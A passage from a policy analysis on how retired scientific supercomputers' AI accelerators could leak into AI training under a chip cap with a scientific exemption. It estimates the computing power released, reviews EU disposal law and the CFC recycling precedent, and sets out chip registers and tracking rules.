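Owners can also postpone the decision by keeping a machine longer. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing in England, told ITPro that centres replaced their machines about every three years a decade ago, but that the large ones in the Top500 now average five or six. He thinks only machines built on ordinary processors are kept longer, and that the biggest cloud companies replace their GPUs as soon as a new model appears. Summit and Sierra used GPUs and ran for six and seven years, so government laboratories seem to be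 an exception.

According to McIntosh-Smith, cloud companies also keep their old GPUs, moving them to another part of the business where they might run services for customers. An AI company that bought retired scientific accelerators could use them the same way and save its newest chips for training.

Parsons says some countries with two or three national centres also stagger their purchases, so that a new machine arrives about every 18 months and the previous leader stays in use as the second most powerful. Under an exemption, this would keep older accelerators in scientific use for longer and delay the decision about where they go next.

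CRIANN, a regional computing centre in Normandy, France, retired its Myria supercomputer in the spring of 2024 and chose to recycle and repurpose the parts, according to Data Center Dynamics, which did not report how much of the machine was recycled and how much was reused. Switzerland's Piz Daint, Italy's Marconi100 and Tokyo's TSUBAME3.0, which retired in 2023 and 2024, were much larger and got most of their speed from Nvidia GPUs. American surplus rules would not have applied to those chips, but the machines' contracts and property records should show who had the right to dispose of them.

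### HPE's remarketing rates

When the rights go to the maker, the hardware may well be resold. HPE, which owns Cray, runs two plants for used equipment, in Erskine, Scotland, and Andover, Massachusetts. Jackie Rafferty, who manages operations at Erskine, told ITPro that the company had handled several supercomputers the year before, with remarketing rates of 98 percent for one and 90 percent for another. Jim O'Grady, a vice president, said the two plants process 4.3 million items a year and remarket about 83 percent of them. About half of the items they process come from offices and half from data centres.

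These figures are good evidence that returning a machine to its maker is not the same as destroying it. HPE sells parts, and says it finds takers for nearly everything in some supercomputers. A regulator would be wrong to treat "returned to manufacturer" as the end of a chip's life.

The rates are much weaker evidence about accelerators. HPE did not name the two machines or say whether they had any GPUs. Both could easily have used only ordinary processors, as most Top500 machines do. Rafferty also did not define remarketing, which might include parts HPE keeps as spares as well as parts it sells.

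It also matters what HPE counts as an asset. Rafferty said that one of the machines produced a very large number of "assets", but ITPro printed the figure as "100,00", which could mean 10,000 or 100,000. Suppose that a machine had 100,000 items, including 10,000 accelerators. At a rate of 98 percent, HPE would have failed to remarket only 2,000 items, so at least 8,000 accelerators would have found a new use. At 90 percent, it would have failed to remarket 10,000 items, and it could have shredded all of the accelerators or none of them.

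Titan's recycler sold the memory and shredded the processors and GPUs. Supercomputers usually have several memory modules for each processor, so a count by item could give a machine like Titan a fairly high remarketing rate even though all its processors and GPUs were destroyed. But if HPE counts a whole server as one item and sells it intact, the accelerators inside would be resold without appearing in the figures.

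Rafferty and O'Grady were also promoting a service, so they had reason to choose their best examples. O'Grady says that HPE sends the 17 percent it doesn't reuse for recycling and that only a small fraction becomes electronic waste, but a later passage in the article treats the whole 17 percent as waste. For a cap, it would be useful to know how many accelerators came in, their serial numbers, and where each one went. HPE may well have that information, because it has to know what it is selling, but it has published only percentages.

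O'Grady expects the newest machines to be harder to process because their makers increasingly cool the chips directly with liquid, and he doubts that many of HPE's competitors will be able to process them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Cheyenne's water-cooled racks suggest that few buyers could run such a machine whole. If he is right, more retired accelerators would pass through a few large companies, which a regulator could inspect more easily than dozens of brokers.

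## 2026 to the early 2030s: How much computing power the next retirements could release

Between 2027 and about 2033, laboratories in the United States and Europe will probably retire nine large GPU supercomputers with a combined speed of about 159,000 H100-equivalents, 28 times that of Summit and Sierra together. More than a quarter of this is in one classified machine, which its owner will probably shred. The owners of the other eight could reuse the chips or recycle them for metal.

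### The retirement schedule

Each speed in this table is the number of chips times the maker's peak 16-bit speed for that model, divided by the H100's 989 teraflops.

| Machine | Accelerator | Chips | Opened | Probable end | Owner at the end | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter, California | Nvidia A100 | 7,168 | 2021 | 2027–28 | US Energy Department | 2,300 |
| Polaris, Illinois | Nvidia A100 | 2,240 | 2022 | 2027–28 | US Energy Department | 700 |
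| LUMI, Finland | AMD MI250X | 11,912 | 2022 | 2027–28 | EuroHPC | 4,600 |
| Leonardo, Italy | Nvidia A100 | 13,824 | 2022 | 2028–29 | EuroHPC | 4,400 |
| Frontier, Tennessee | AMD MI250X | about 37,600 | 2022 | 2029–30 | US Energy Department | 14,600 |
| Alps, Switzerland | Nvidia GH200 | 10,752 | 2024 | 2029–32 | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,800 |
| Aurora, Illinois | Intel Max 1550 | 63,744 | 2025 | 2030–33 | US Energy Department | 53,600 |
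| El Capitan, California | AMD MI300A | 44,544 | 2025 | 2030–33 | US Energy Department | 44,100 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 | 2025 | 2030–33 | EuroHPC | 24,000 |

None of the nine machines appears to have a published shutdown date. The end dates for the first five are based on plans for those machines or their successors, and the dates for the other four are based on the usual five to eight years of service. The owner column could also mislead, because a supplier may hold the disposal rights even where a government owns the machine.

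Aurora's speed is the least certain. Its peak on the Top500 list is about 2 exaflops at 64 bits, or 31 teraflops per chip, but Intel rates the chip at 52 teraflops. If the chips fall short of their rating by the same proportion at 16 bits, Aurora has about 32,000 H100-equivalents, not 53,600.

Perlmutter, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, will run alongside its successor, Doudna, for a while. NERSC's director told SiliconANGLE (2025) that he planned to deploy Doudna at the end of 2026. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) offered researchers time on Perlmutter and Polaris for the 2026–27 allocation year, so neither should close before the middle of 2027. A NERSC roadmap (2025) shows another system arriving in 2030 or later, so Doudna's chips could retire in the 2030s.

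LUMI's replacement is also on order. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys supercomputers with member states, signed the contract for LUMI-AI in August 2026 with a budget of €387.8 million (EuroHPC JU (2026)). CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts both machines, expects to deploy LUMI-AI in the second half of 2027 and will use LUMI until then. *Dansk andel i arbejdet med en pan-europæisk supercomputer*, on the Danish trade site Kemifokus, also gives 2027 as the replacement year, but LUMI announced only that the new system would "eventually replace" the old one.

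Leonardo will probably run longer than originally planned. *LEONARDO* (2023), a technical description of the machine, gives a planned operational lifetime of five years, which would end in 2027 or 2028. But CINECA, the Italian consortium that runs it, budgeted three years of operating costs for an upgrade called LISA. The partners inaugurated that upgrade in June 2026, along with a quantum computer that they plan to improve in 2027 (EuroHPC JU (2026)). These plans suggest Leonardo will run until about 2029.

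The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) expects Frontier's successor, Discovery, to arrive in 2028 and open to users in 2029. Oak Ridge ran Titan for about a year after its successor, Summit, opened, and a similar overlap would end Frontier's service in 2029 or 2030. The laboratory's roadmap in *Two Decades of Leadership* (Shankar, 2025) includes another system in 2032.

All five accelerator models in the table have a TPP of at least 4,800, so US rules put them in the upper export-control tier. Unless officials raise the threshold, the American laboratories will have to treat these chips as high-risk property.

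### What EU law allows at the end

EuroHPC owns LUMI, Leonardo and JUPITER, and EU law sets out what it may do with them. Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018) covers LUMI and Leonardo as "pre-exascale" machines, which have between 100 petaflops and 1 exaflop. EuroHPC's Governing Board, made up of the European Commission and the participating countries, can choose among three outcomes:

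- It can transfer the machine to the hosting entity, the organisation that runs it.
- It can sell the machine to another entity.
- It can decommission the machine, and EuroHPC and the host then split the cost equally.

The board cannot do any of these until four years after the machine passes its acceptance test. For LUMI and Leonardo, which both opened in 2022, that period ends in about 2026 or 2027.

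*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2021) replaced the older law but kept its rules in force for machines that EuroHPC had already begun buying. For newer "high-end" machines, a category that the Commission's proposal limited to exascale systems and above (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*), the same three options become available after five years. JUPITER opened in September 2025, so EuroHPC could not sell it before the autumn of 2030. The regulation also schedules EuroHPC to close at the end of 2033, when separate winding-up rules would cover any machine it still owned.

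Under the 2021 rules, the Commission holds half of the votes on a disposal, and the countries that paid for the machine share the other half in proportion to their contributions. A decision needs 75 percent of the votes, so the Commission can block a sale on its own, and so can a country that paid more than half of the countries' combined contribution. For JUPITER, that country is probably Germany.

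The ownership clauses put no conditions on the buyer, which could be an AI company, and don't require it to report where the chips go. If the machine is transferred to the host instead, the clauses don't stop the host from reselling it. The host must pay EuroHPC the machine's residual value, calculated by a method the two agree on in advance. If they use ordinary depreciation, that value could be close to zero after five or six years, while Leonardo's 13,824 A100s would be worth about $86 million at Core 4 Solutions' asking price of $6,200 per chip. A cap would widen this gap and give the host more reason to sell.

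The EU system has some advantages over the American one for a regulator. The law gives several years' notice of the earliest possible sale, and one board makes the decision, whereas no comparable single body decides what happens to an American machine. The EU's rules on public access to documents also apply to EuroHPC, so an outsider could at least request the papers on LUMI's disposal.

### Summit as a worked example

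A simple estimate of the computing power that a retired machine releases is:

released capacity = chips × share working × share resold × speed relative to an H100

Summit's chip count and chip performance are well known. Its 27,648 V100s have a 16-bit peak of 3.46 exaflops, or about 3,500 H100-equivalents. Summit could have released that much only if every chip worked and was sold.

A buyer who kept the whole machine together could use it to train AI models. Training time is the number of operations in the training run divided by the machine's sustained speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so training reaches only a fraction of the theoretical peak. For old hardware, 30 percent seems reasonable. LUMI (2025) reached 2.35 exaflops, about half of its theoretical 16-bit speed, on a benchmark that mixes precisions and suits such chips well. Real training usually reaches a smaller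 fraction.

At 30 percent, Summit sustains 1.04 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 10^24 operations, the largest that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would permit, takes about 11 days. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, takes about 223 days.

Electricity would not be a great obstacle. Summit was a 13-megawatt system, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. At the roughly $1 million per megawatt per year that Jacobson gave for New Mexico, 223 days of electricity would cost about $8 million, compared with about $2.8 million for the V100s at hobbyists' prices. The buyer would also need servers, a network, a building with enough power and cooling, and experienced staff, which would probably cost much more than the chips.

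### Frontier as a worked example

OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* describes about 9,400 nodes with four AMD MI250X accelerators each, or 37,600 chips. AMD rates the MI250X at 383 teraflops at 16-bit precision, so the chips have a combined peak of 14.4 exaflops, or about 14,600 H100-equivalents. That is four times Summit's speed with about a third more chips.

The table compares training times at 30 percent of peak for machines that a single buyer keeps whole:

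| Machine | 16-bit peak | 10^24 operations | 2 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 3.5 exaflops | 11 days | 223 days |
| Leonardo | 4.3 exaflops | 9 days | 179 days |
| Frontier | 14.4 exaflops | 2.7 days | 54 days |
| JUPITER | 23.7 exaflops | 1.6 days | 33 days |

These times are for a buyer who gets all the chips, with every one working. For Frontier, it might be more realistic to estimate that 95 percent of the chips work and half of those are resold. That gives 37,600 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.387, or about 6,900 H100-equivalents. If one buyer got all of them, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations would take 113 days.

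The 95 percent figure is a guess, but the evidence suggests it is not far off. About 1 percent of Cheyenne's nodes failed in its last six months, when staff had stopped repairing them. At that rate, 89 percent would still work after six years without repairs. Laboratories do make repairs, so the share working on the last day depends mostly on how long spare parts last. Summit was still available for nearly 99 percent of its scheduled hours in its final year.

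Cheyenne had no GPUs, though, and GPUs can age differently. Titan's needed three rounds of rework, and Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues found that their reliability depended heavily on how well the machine cooled them. Even if 5 percent of the remaining GPUs failed each year and none were replaced, 74 percent would still work after six years. Losses would matter more after the sale, because the buyer would have no spares contract.

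### The case that it is negligible

The main argument for ignoring retired chips is that new production adds far more computing power. For example, the US Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory, which runs Aurora and Polaris, is to get two machines, Solstice and Equinox, with 100,000 and 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Business Wire. Each Blackwell is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so Solstice alone would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than all nine machines in the schedule combined.

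Worldwide production is larger still. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip package separately, so that is three million packages, or nearly seven million H100-equivalents. Even if every chip in the nine machines were resold, their 159,000 H100-equivalents, spread over seven years, would come to about a third of one percent of that per year.

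Old chips also use more power for the same work. Summit needed about 3.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, counting the whole machine. A Blackwell chip draws around 1 kilowatt, so even if the rest of the server and the cooling doubled that, it would need about 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Power use is a weaker argument against reusing the next machines to retire. LUMI's benchmark results imply that it drew about 7.1 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is less than twice the Blackwell estimate, and an AI company that could not get new chips would probably accept it.

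The V100 was limited by its memory. A model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so just storing it would take 22 of Summit's V100s, compared with five H100s. The MI250X has 128 gigabytes, more than the H100's 80, so three would be enough. The chips in Aurora and El Capitan also have 128 gigabytes. Most of the coming retirements therefore can't be dismissed for lack of memory.

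Connecting the chips is a harder problem. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results many times a minute, and a supercomputer's network is built into its room. A dealer who sells the nodes one by one preserves the fast links inside each node but not the network between them. To match the training times in the table, a buyer would have to reassemble the machine or build a new network, which would take skilled people and perhaps a year.

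The physical form of the newer chips also limits what a dealer can do with them. LUMI and Frontier are HPE Cray EX systems, which use direct liquid cooling. Nvidia's GH200 and AMD's MI300A each combine an accelerator with an ordinary processor, so a buyer can't plug one into an existing server as hobbyists do with V100s. But a node with such chips is a nearly complete computer, which a buyer with the right cooling could run without adding processors.

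A lack of software may also deter buyers, especially for Aurora, which has a third of the total speed in the schedule. Few AI companies write software for its Intel Max chips. AMD's chips once faced the same objection, but the Finnish company Silo AI developed its large language models on LUMI's AMD MI250Xs, according to LUMI.

A retired scientific machine may already have been doing AI work. More than half of LUMI's computing resources had gone to AI-related research and innovation by mid-2025. If an AI company bought the whole machine, the net addition to AI computing would be less than half of its 4,600 H100-equivalents. Supporters of a cap might conclude that the exemption had already failed, since the chips were being used for AI before any were sold.

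### Why a cap changes the comparison

Most of this argument depends on new chips being plentiful, and a cap would make them scarce. Suppose that each accelerator under the earlier hypothetical cap of 100,000 a year is about as fast as an H100. Alps, Aurora and JUPITER together have about 88,000 H100-equivalents. If 95 percent of the chips worked and owners resold half of them over the four years from 2030, resales would add about 10,500 H100-equivalents a year, a tenth of the cap. Under a full halt to production like the one Knaan Harpaz proposed, retired machines would be one of the few places where an AI company could get more accelerators.

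The amount that leaks would also grow. CSC expects LUMI-AI to have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI, and Doudna's planners expect a tenfold increase in performance. Chips that laboratories buy under an exemption in 2027 would come onto the market in about 2033. Solstice would release more than everything in the schedule if it counted as a scientific machine. A regulator might dispute that classification, since Solstice's builders describe it as an AI supercomputer.

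A low limit on cluster size would make even small sales important. Scher and colleagues' limits are 16 H100-equivalents, or about 21 Summit nodes, and 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. This table gives the number of chips that reach the speed limit, the largest lot that stays within both limits, and the number of such lots that each machine could supply:

| Machine | Chips equal to 16 H100s | Largest lot within both limits | Speed of that lot | Lots per machine |
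|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit (16 GB chips) | 127 | 80 chips | 10 H100-equivalents | 346 |
| Leonardo (64 GB) | 51 | 20 chips | 6 H100-equivalents | 692 |
| Frontier (128 GB) | 42 | 10 chips | 4 H100-equivalents | 3,760 |
| JUPITER (96 GB) | 16 | 13 chips | 13 H100-equivalents | about 1,850 |

Ten of Frontier's chips fit in three nodes, which a buyer could move in a van. A laboratory that split Frontier into lots of ten chips would have 3,760 buyers, and none of them would have a cluster that needed monitoring.

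One such lot could not train a large model. Ten MI250Xs running at 30 percent of peak perform about 3.6 × 10^22 operations a year, so a training run of 10^24 operations would take 28 years. The danger would come from owners who joined many lots over the internet to train a model, or who ran models that others had already trained. Whether training across many lots is practical depends on how far methods for training over slow connections improve. Hobbyists already run trained models on $100 V100s.

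### Which assumption matters most

Frontier also shows how much each term in the estimate affects the result. Starting from 6,900 H100-equivalents, this table changes one term at a time:

| Term | Low | High | Result (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 37,600 | 37,900 | 6,900 to 7,000 |
| Share working | 74 percent | 99 percent | 5,400 to 7,200 |
| Speed relative to an H100 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 3,500 to 6,900 |
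| Share resold | 0 | 98 percent | 0 to 13,600 |

The chip count varies because OLCF also describes the system as 74 cabinets of 128 nodes, which is slightly more than 9,400 nodes. The low speed figure is for 8-bit work, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit work and an MI250X does no faster. The high resale figure is the higher of the two remarketing rates that HPE gave ITPro for whole supercomputers.

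The share of GPUs resold matters most by a wide margin. Past retirements give no firm value for it, because most of Titan's and Sierra's GPUs went to shredders and nobody has published where Summit's went. Argonne kept a GPU extension to its Theta supercomputer and rebuilt it as a new machine called Sophia, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Argonne National Lab retires Theta supercomputer*, so none of that hardware was resold, at least for the time being.

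It is also the only term that a price can change much. Engineers fixed the number and speed of Frontier's chips when they designed the machine, and staff can prevent only some failures. But the owner, or whoever holds the disposal rights, decides whether to sell, and a cap would raise the price buyers offer.

El Capitan's chips probably wouldn't be resold at any price, because the machine is used for nuclear weapons work. Excluding it reduces the nine machines' total from 159,000 to about 115,000 H100-equivalents. If 95 percent of the remaining chips work, every 10 percent of those that owners resold would add about 11,000 H100-equivalents to the secondary market, roughly three times Summit's total computing power.

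## Tracking exempt chips to the end of their lives

No government has capped AI chips, so we have no direct evidence of how well a scientific exemption would work. The nearest precedent is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under which countries limited and then phased out production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1992 the member countries decided not to count recycled CFCs toward the limits, and smugglers began selling new CFCs as recycled ones.

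### Recycled CFCs and the black market

Under the protocol, a country's consumption is what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports. At first, used CFCs that crossed a border counted the same as new ones. The members dropped that rule at their fourth meeting with UNEP's *Decision IV/24*, which left imports and exports of used and recycled substances out of the calculation as long as countries still reported them. The change made sense because reused gas replaces gas that a factory would otherwise have to make.

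Industrial countries banned the production and import of new CFCs in 1996, according to Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South*. UIA's *Preventing illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of world problems, says that people still needed CFCs to refill old refrigerators and air conditioners, and that smuggled new gas was cheaper than legally recycled gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that does undercover investigations, reported that smugglers declared new CFCs as recycled material or labelled them as legal substitutes.

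The agency's *Unfinished Business* put the illegal trade in the mid-1990s at 20,000 tonnes a year. Saoshiro gives the same figure and says it was about 20 percent of world production, while UIA reports estimates of up to 30,000 tonnes. For Europe, Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* gives about 8,000 tonnes in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996, based on figures from the Dehon Group, which had about a third of the European market. These amounts are the difference between total sales, estimated from Dehon's own sales, and the legal supply from permitted production, stockpiles and recycling. None of these estimates separates gas disguised as recycled from gas smuggled in other ways, so false recycling labels could account for a small part of the trade or most of it.

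In 1997, five years after they stopped counting recycled gas, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to an amendment to license the trade. Countries must license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed substances, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). Ratification was slow, and only 63 countries had accepted the amendment when the agency wrote *Unfinished Business*. Trade licences also do little about secret factories. The agency's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* attributes 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emissions between 2012 and 2019 to illegal production and use in China.

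A scientific exemption could create similar incentives, since it would let some users obtain chips that others could not. The treaty similarly allowed developing countries to keep making CFCs for their own needs until 2010. China's CFC output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, and the Environmental Investigation Agency believed that significant amounts were going to Europe and the United States.

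The comparison fails in other ways. Unlike CFCs, accelerators have serial numbers. A CFC smuggler also needed a factory that was still producing the gas, and far fewer factories can make advanced chips, so it would be hard to find new chips to pass off as old laboratory ones. Most importantly, recycled CFCs had either counted against a limit when they were first made or were older than the limits, so selling them honestly did the treaty no harm. But a laboratory could sell an exempt chip to an AI company with truthful papers, and the company would still gain computing power that had never counted against the cap.

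### Chip registers in published proposals

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking whether anyone has broken rules on training large AI models. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and their owners would keep records showing which training run produced each snapshot. Governments would also need a directory of who owns each chip. Otherwise, an owner could train a model on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

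Monitors would count the chips made at the factory and follow them through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its buyer, its unique number would go into the directory under the buyer's name. The entry would have to change whenever someone resold or damaged the chip.

Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. An owner who had secretly sold one could not produce it. If a share *f* of a machine's chips is missing, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one missing chip with probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a laboratory that had sold 1 percent of its chips, inspectors would need to ask for about 230. In a machine the size of Frontier, 1 percent is 376 chips, or about 145 H100-equivalents. For the same chance of catching the sale of 42 chips,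 equivalent to 16 H100s, they would need to ask for about 2,000. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so even the larger sample would need only about two inspectors per machine.

Scientific programs such as climate models run on the same chips as AI, and he knows of no straightforward way for a chip to detect which it is running. He therefore expects some chips to be exempt from saving snapshots, and would also like to exempt some used for teaching and small research projects. Laboratories would still be in the directory. The only buyers he suggests leaving out of the whole system are individuals, who buy few data-centre chips.

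Shavit says less about the end of a chip's life. He suggests an investigation if one owner reports many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, and he expects such cases to be rare. But retiring any supercomputer would create such a case, with thousands of chips leaving the directory within weeks.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has more detailed rules for retirement. Each government would have 120 days to register its chip clusters above the threshold, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, a government would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move. Broken, surplus and retired chips would count as working until that body had certified their destruction. Nobody could salvage or resell the components without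 the body's permission.

The register would cover clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold the draft calls a best guess. Sixteen H100s could finish a training run of 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires approval, in about a week. The draft also estimates that 16 is near the smallest cluster size governments could find. It expects clusters of 10,000 chips to be easy to locate and those below 100 to be quite difficult, and it allows two years to register everything between 16 and 100. It adds that the threshold may need to fall to 8.

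The draft doesn't require owners to register loose chips below the threshold, on the assumption that few will be left once governments have catalogued the clusters. But a retired supercomputer could supply thousands of them. The draft is also unclear about what buyers of small lots must do. One clause requires notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, but under the commentary, governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above 1 H100-equivalent.

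### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help prove its location by answering messages from computers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, so another machine cannot reply in its place. This check might reveal that a chip had gone from Texas to China. It would be much less useful for detecting a sale from a laboratory in Tennessee to an AI company in Virginia, since both could be within the same 1,000 kilometres.

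The chip also has to be switched on, connected and running the right software. Scher and colleagues note that today's chips have no tracking firmware (built-in software that controls the hardware), and that owners could refuse to install it. They suggest bundling the firmware with security updates that owners want, but don't expect this to stop a determined government. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop tracking that a capable state would struggle to defeat. They think older chips could then be retrofitted in one or two years if their locations were already known. Many of the accelerators due to be retired may leave their laboratories before then.

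The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill sponsored by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version would have given the Commerce Department a year to write rules on reporting unapproved chip movements and changes of user. ZDNet Korea reported that it did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that it accepted their existing security practices.

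Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from another House committee, says the bill requires location verification. Both accounts could be right if a company may verify a location by other means, such as visiting the customer.

The Senate included the bill in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep it in the final text. His was the last approval needed, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. Marketplace's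 *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published the day Scott agreed, quoted the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. That estimate is probably too low, given Scott's approval.

The version of the act that Eastland describes directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them out of countries such as China. It would do little to help enforce a cap with a scientific exemption, because it would not apply to sales within the United States. A foreign university that sold its chips to a local AI company might also satisfy the law, because the chips would still be in an approved country.

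The act could still make tracking technology more common. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report the location of processors for government audits. A regulator could ask laboratories to run similar software, although it would stop working once staff powered a machine down to retire it.

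### One exempt chip, from factory to shredder

Suppose a maker produces an accelerator in 2028, a national laboratory installs it in an exempt supercomputer in 2029, and the machine retires in 2035. The scheme in this table combines Shavit's directory with the transfer and destruction rules of the draft treaty, and fills the gaps with one plausible division of labour.

| Step | Who reports | Who checks |
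|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The maker lists the chip's serial number and model. | Monitors compare the list with the factory's output. |
| Installation | The laboratory records the machine and node that hold the chip. | Inspectors ask to see randomly chosen serial numbers. |
| Failure and replacement | The laboratory reports the failed chip and the spare that replaces it. | The regulator collects the failed chip. |
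| Transfer | The old and new owners both report, 14 days ahead. | The regulator approves the move and inspects the chip on arrival. |
| Retirement | Whoever holds the disposal rights submits a plan before dismantling begins. | Inspectors compare every chip with the register. |
| Destruction | The contractor reports each serial number. | An inspector reads the number and watches the shredding. |

At manufacture, the main risk is recording the wrong number. An accelerator is a chip package mounted on a circuit board, and a repairer can move the package to a different board. A register of board numbers would then no longer show where the chip is. The register should use the number burned into the chip, which Shavit expects inspectors to be able to read electronically and physically. The factory's list should also include chips that fail testing, because a maker could sell a partly working chip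 as a slower model.

**Installation.** Spare chips are easy to overlook. The old Los Alamos clusters that went to the PRObE project came with about 20 percent extra parts. For a machine the size of Frontier, the same proportion of spares would be about 7,500 accelerators, or 2,900 H100-equivalents, in a storeroom. These chips would be exempt, in working order and not needed for current research, so they would be the easiest to sell without slowing the machine. Inspectors would have to include the storeroom when they chose serial numbers to check.

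**Failure and replacement.** A laboratory could report working chips as broken and sell them. If 2 percent of Frontier's chips failed each year and the laboratory reported 3 percent, it could sell 376 working chips a year. That is about 145 H100-equivalents, nine times the threshold in the draft treaty. A regulator could compare failure rates between machines, but a higher rate would prove little. In the study of Titan's GPUs, cooling had a large effect on how long they lasted, so an honest laboratory with poor cooling might report 3 percent too.

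Requiring the laboratory to hand in each failed chip would be more reliable. Scher and colleagues' rule has this effect, because it counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. To cheat, a laboratory would need a dead chip with the right number on it. It could forge one by altering the printed number, since a dead chip can't report its number electronically. An inspector with doubts might have to take the package apart.

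Laboratories normally get replacements under a service contract, and the company that takes back a failed accelerator may repair it and send it to another customer. The register would have to record the chip's transfer to that company. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments monitor the repair trade and buy broken chips at a reduced price to destroy them. That price would have to compete with repairers' offers, which a cap would push up.

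The draft treaty allows annual production limits high enough to replace ageing chips. If a country could claim a new chip for each one it retired, an owner who hid a working chip and falsely reported it as retired would have both the old chip and its replacement.

Technicians usually know which chips still work, so rewards for informants could help. The US Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected in illegal export cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would exclude federal employees acting within the scope of their duties. Most staff at the US national laboratories work for contractors, so a similar scheme for a cap could include them.

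EHI, which bought Sandia's Paragon, had no duty to tell anyone if it resold the machine. Under a tracking scheme, each new owner would have to report, so one careless owner could leave a gap in the record. A small company that bought ten chips might close, move or forget to report. The regulator would also need to know about changes of use when the chips stay in place, such as a laboratory renting most of its machine to an AI company.

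Exempt chips are most exposed to diversion while workers take a retired machine apart. Titan's removal took more than three weeks, followed by a long truck journey to the recycler. Inspectors would have to count the chips at the loading dock, seal the crates for the journey, and count the chips again at the recycling plant. The same checks would have to apply if a supplier held the disposal rights.

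A donated chip could stay in the register much longer. Some Ranger nodes in South Africa were running 18 years after the machine opened. An accelerator installed in 2029 might still work in 2047, so the regulator would need records that outlast several owners and perhaps some of the companies that made the machine.

An inspector would need only about eleven days to watch the shredding of the chips from a machine the size of Frontier, once workers had removed them. This assumes a rate of 3,500 chips a day, which Oak Ridge's contractor managed with disk drives. The inspector must read each chip's number before the chip is shredded, because nobody can read it afterwards.

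A weapons laboratory might refuse to admit a foreign inspector. The draft treaty allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated monitoring and less on visits. A government could also send its own inspector with a security clearance, but other countries would then have to trust that inspector's report.

### Alternatives to following every chip

A regime could avoid some of this work by counting a chip against the cap when it leaves exempt use. Suppose AI companies may receive 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and buy all of Frontier's chips, which total about 14,600 H100-equivalents. The regulator would subtract those from the year's allowance, leaving about 85,400 for new chips. It would have to know how many working chips left the laboratory, but not where each one went, so it could stop tracking them at that point.

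The deduction would have to be based on speed. If every old chip counted as one new chip under the cap, an AI company would have to give up a new chip to get a V100, which has an eighth of the speed of an H100. Few would, so the rule would in effect ban resale. A deduction would also be impossible under a complete halt to production like Knaan Harpaz's, because there would be no allowance to deduct from. A laboratory could avoid the deduction by claiming that the chips were still in scientific use, so the regulator would need to check what the machine was doing.

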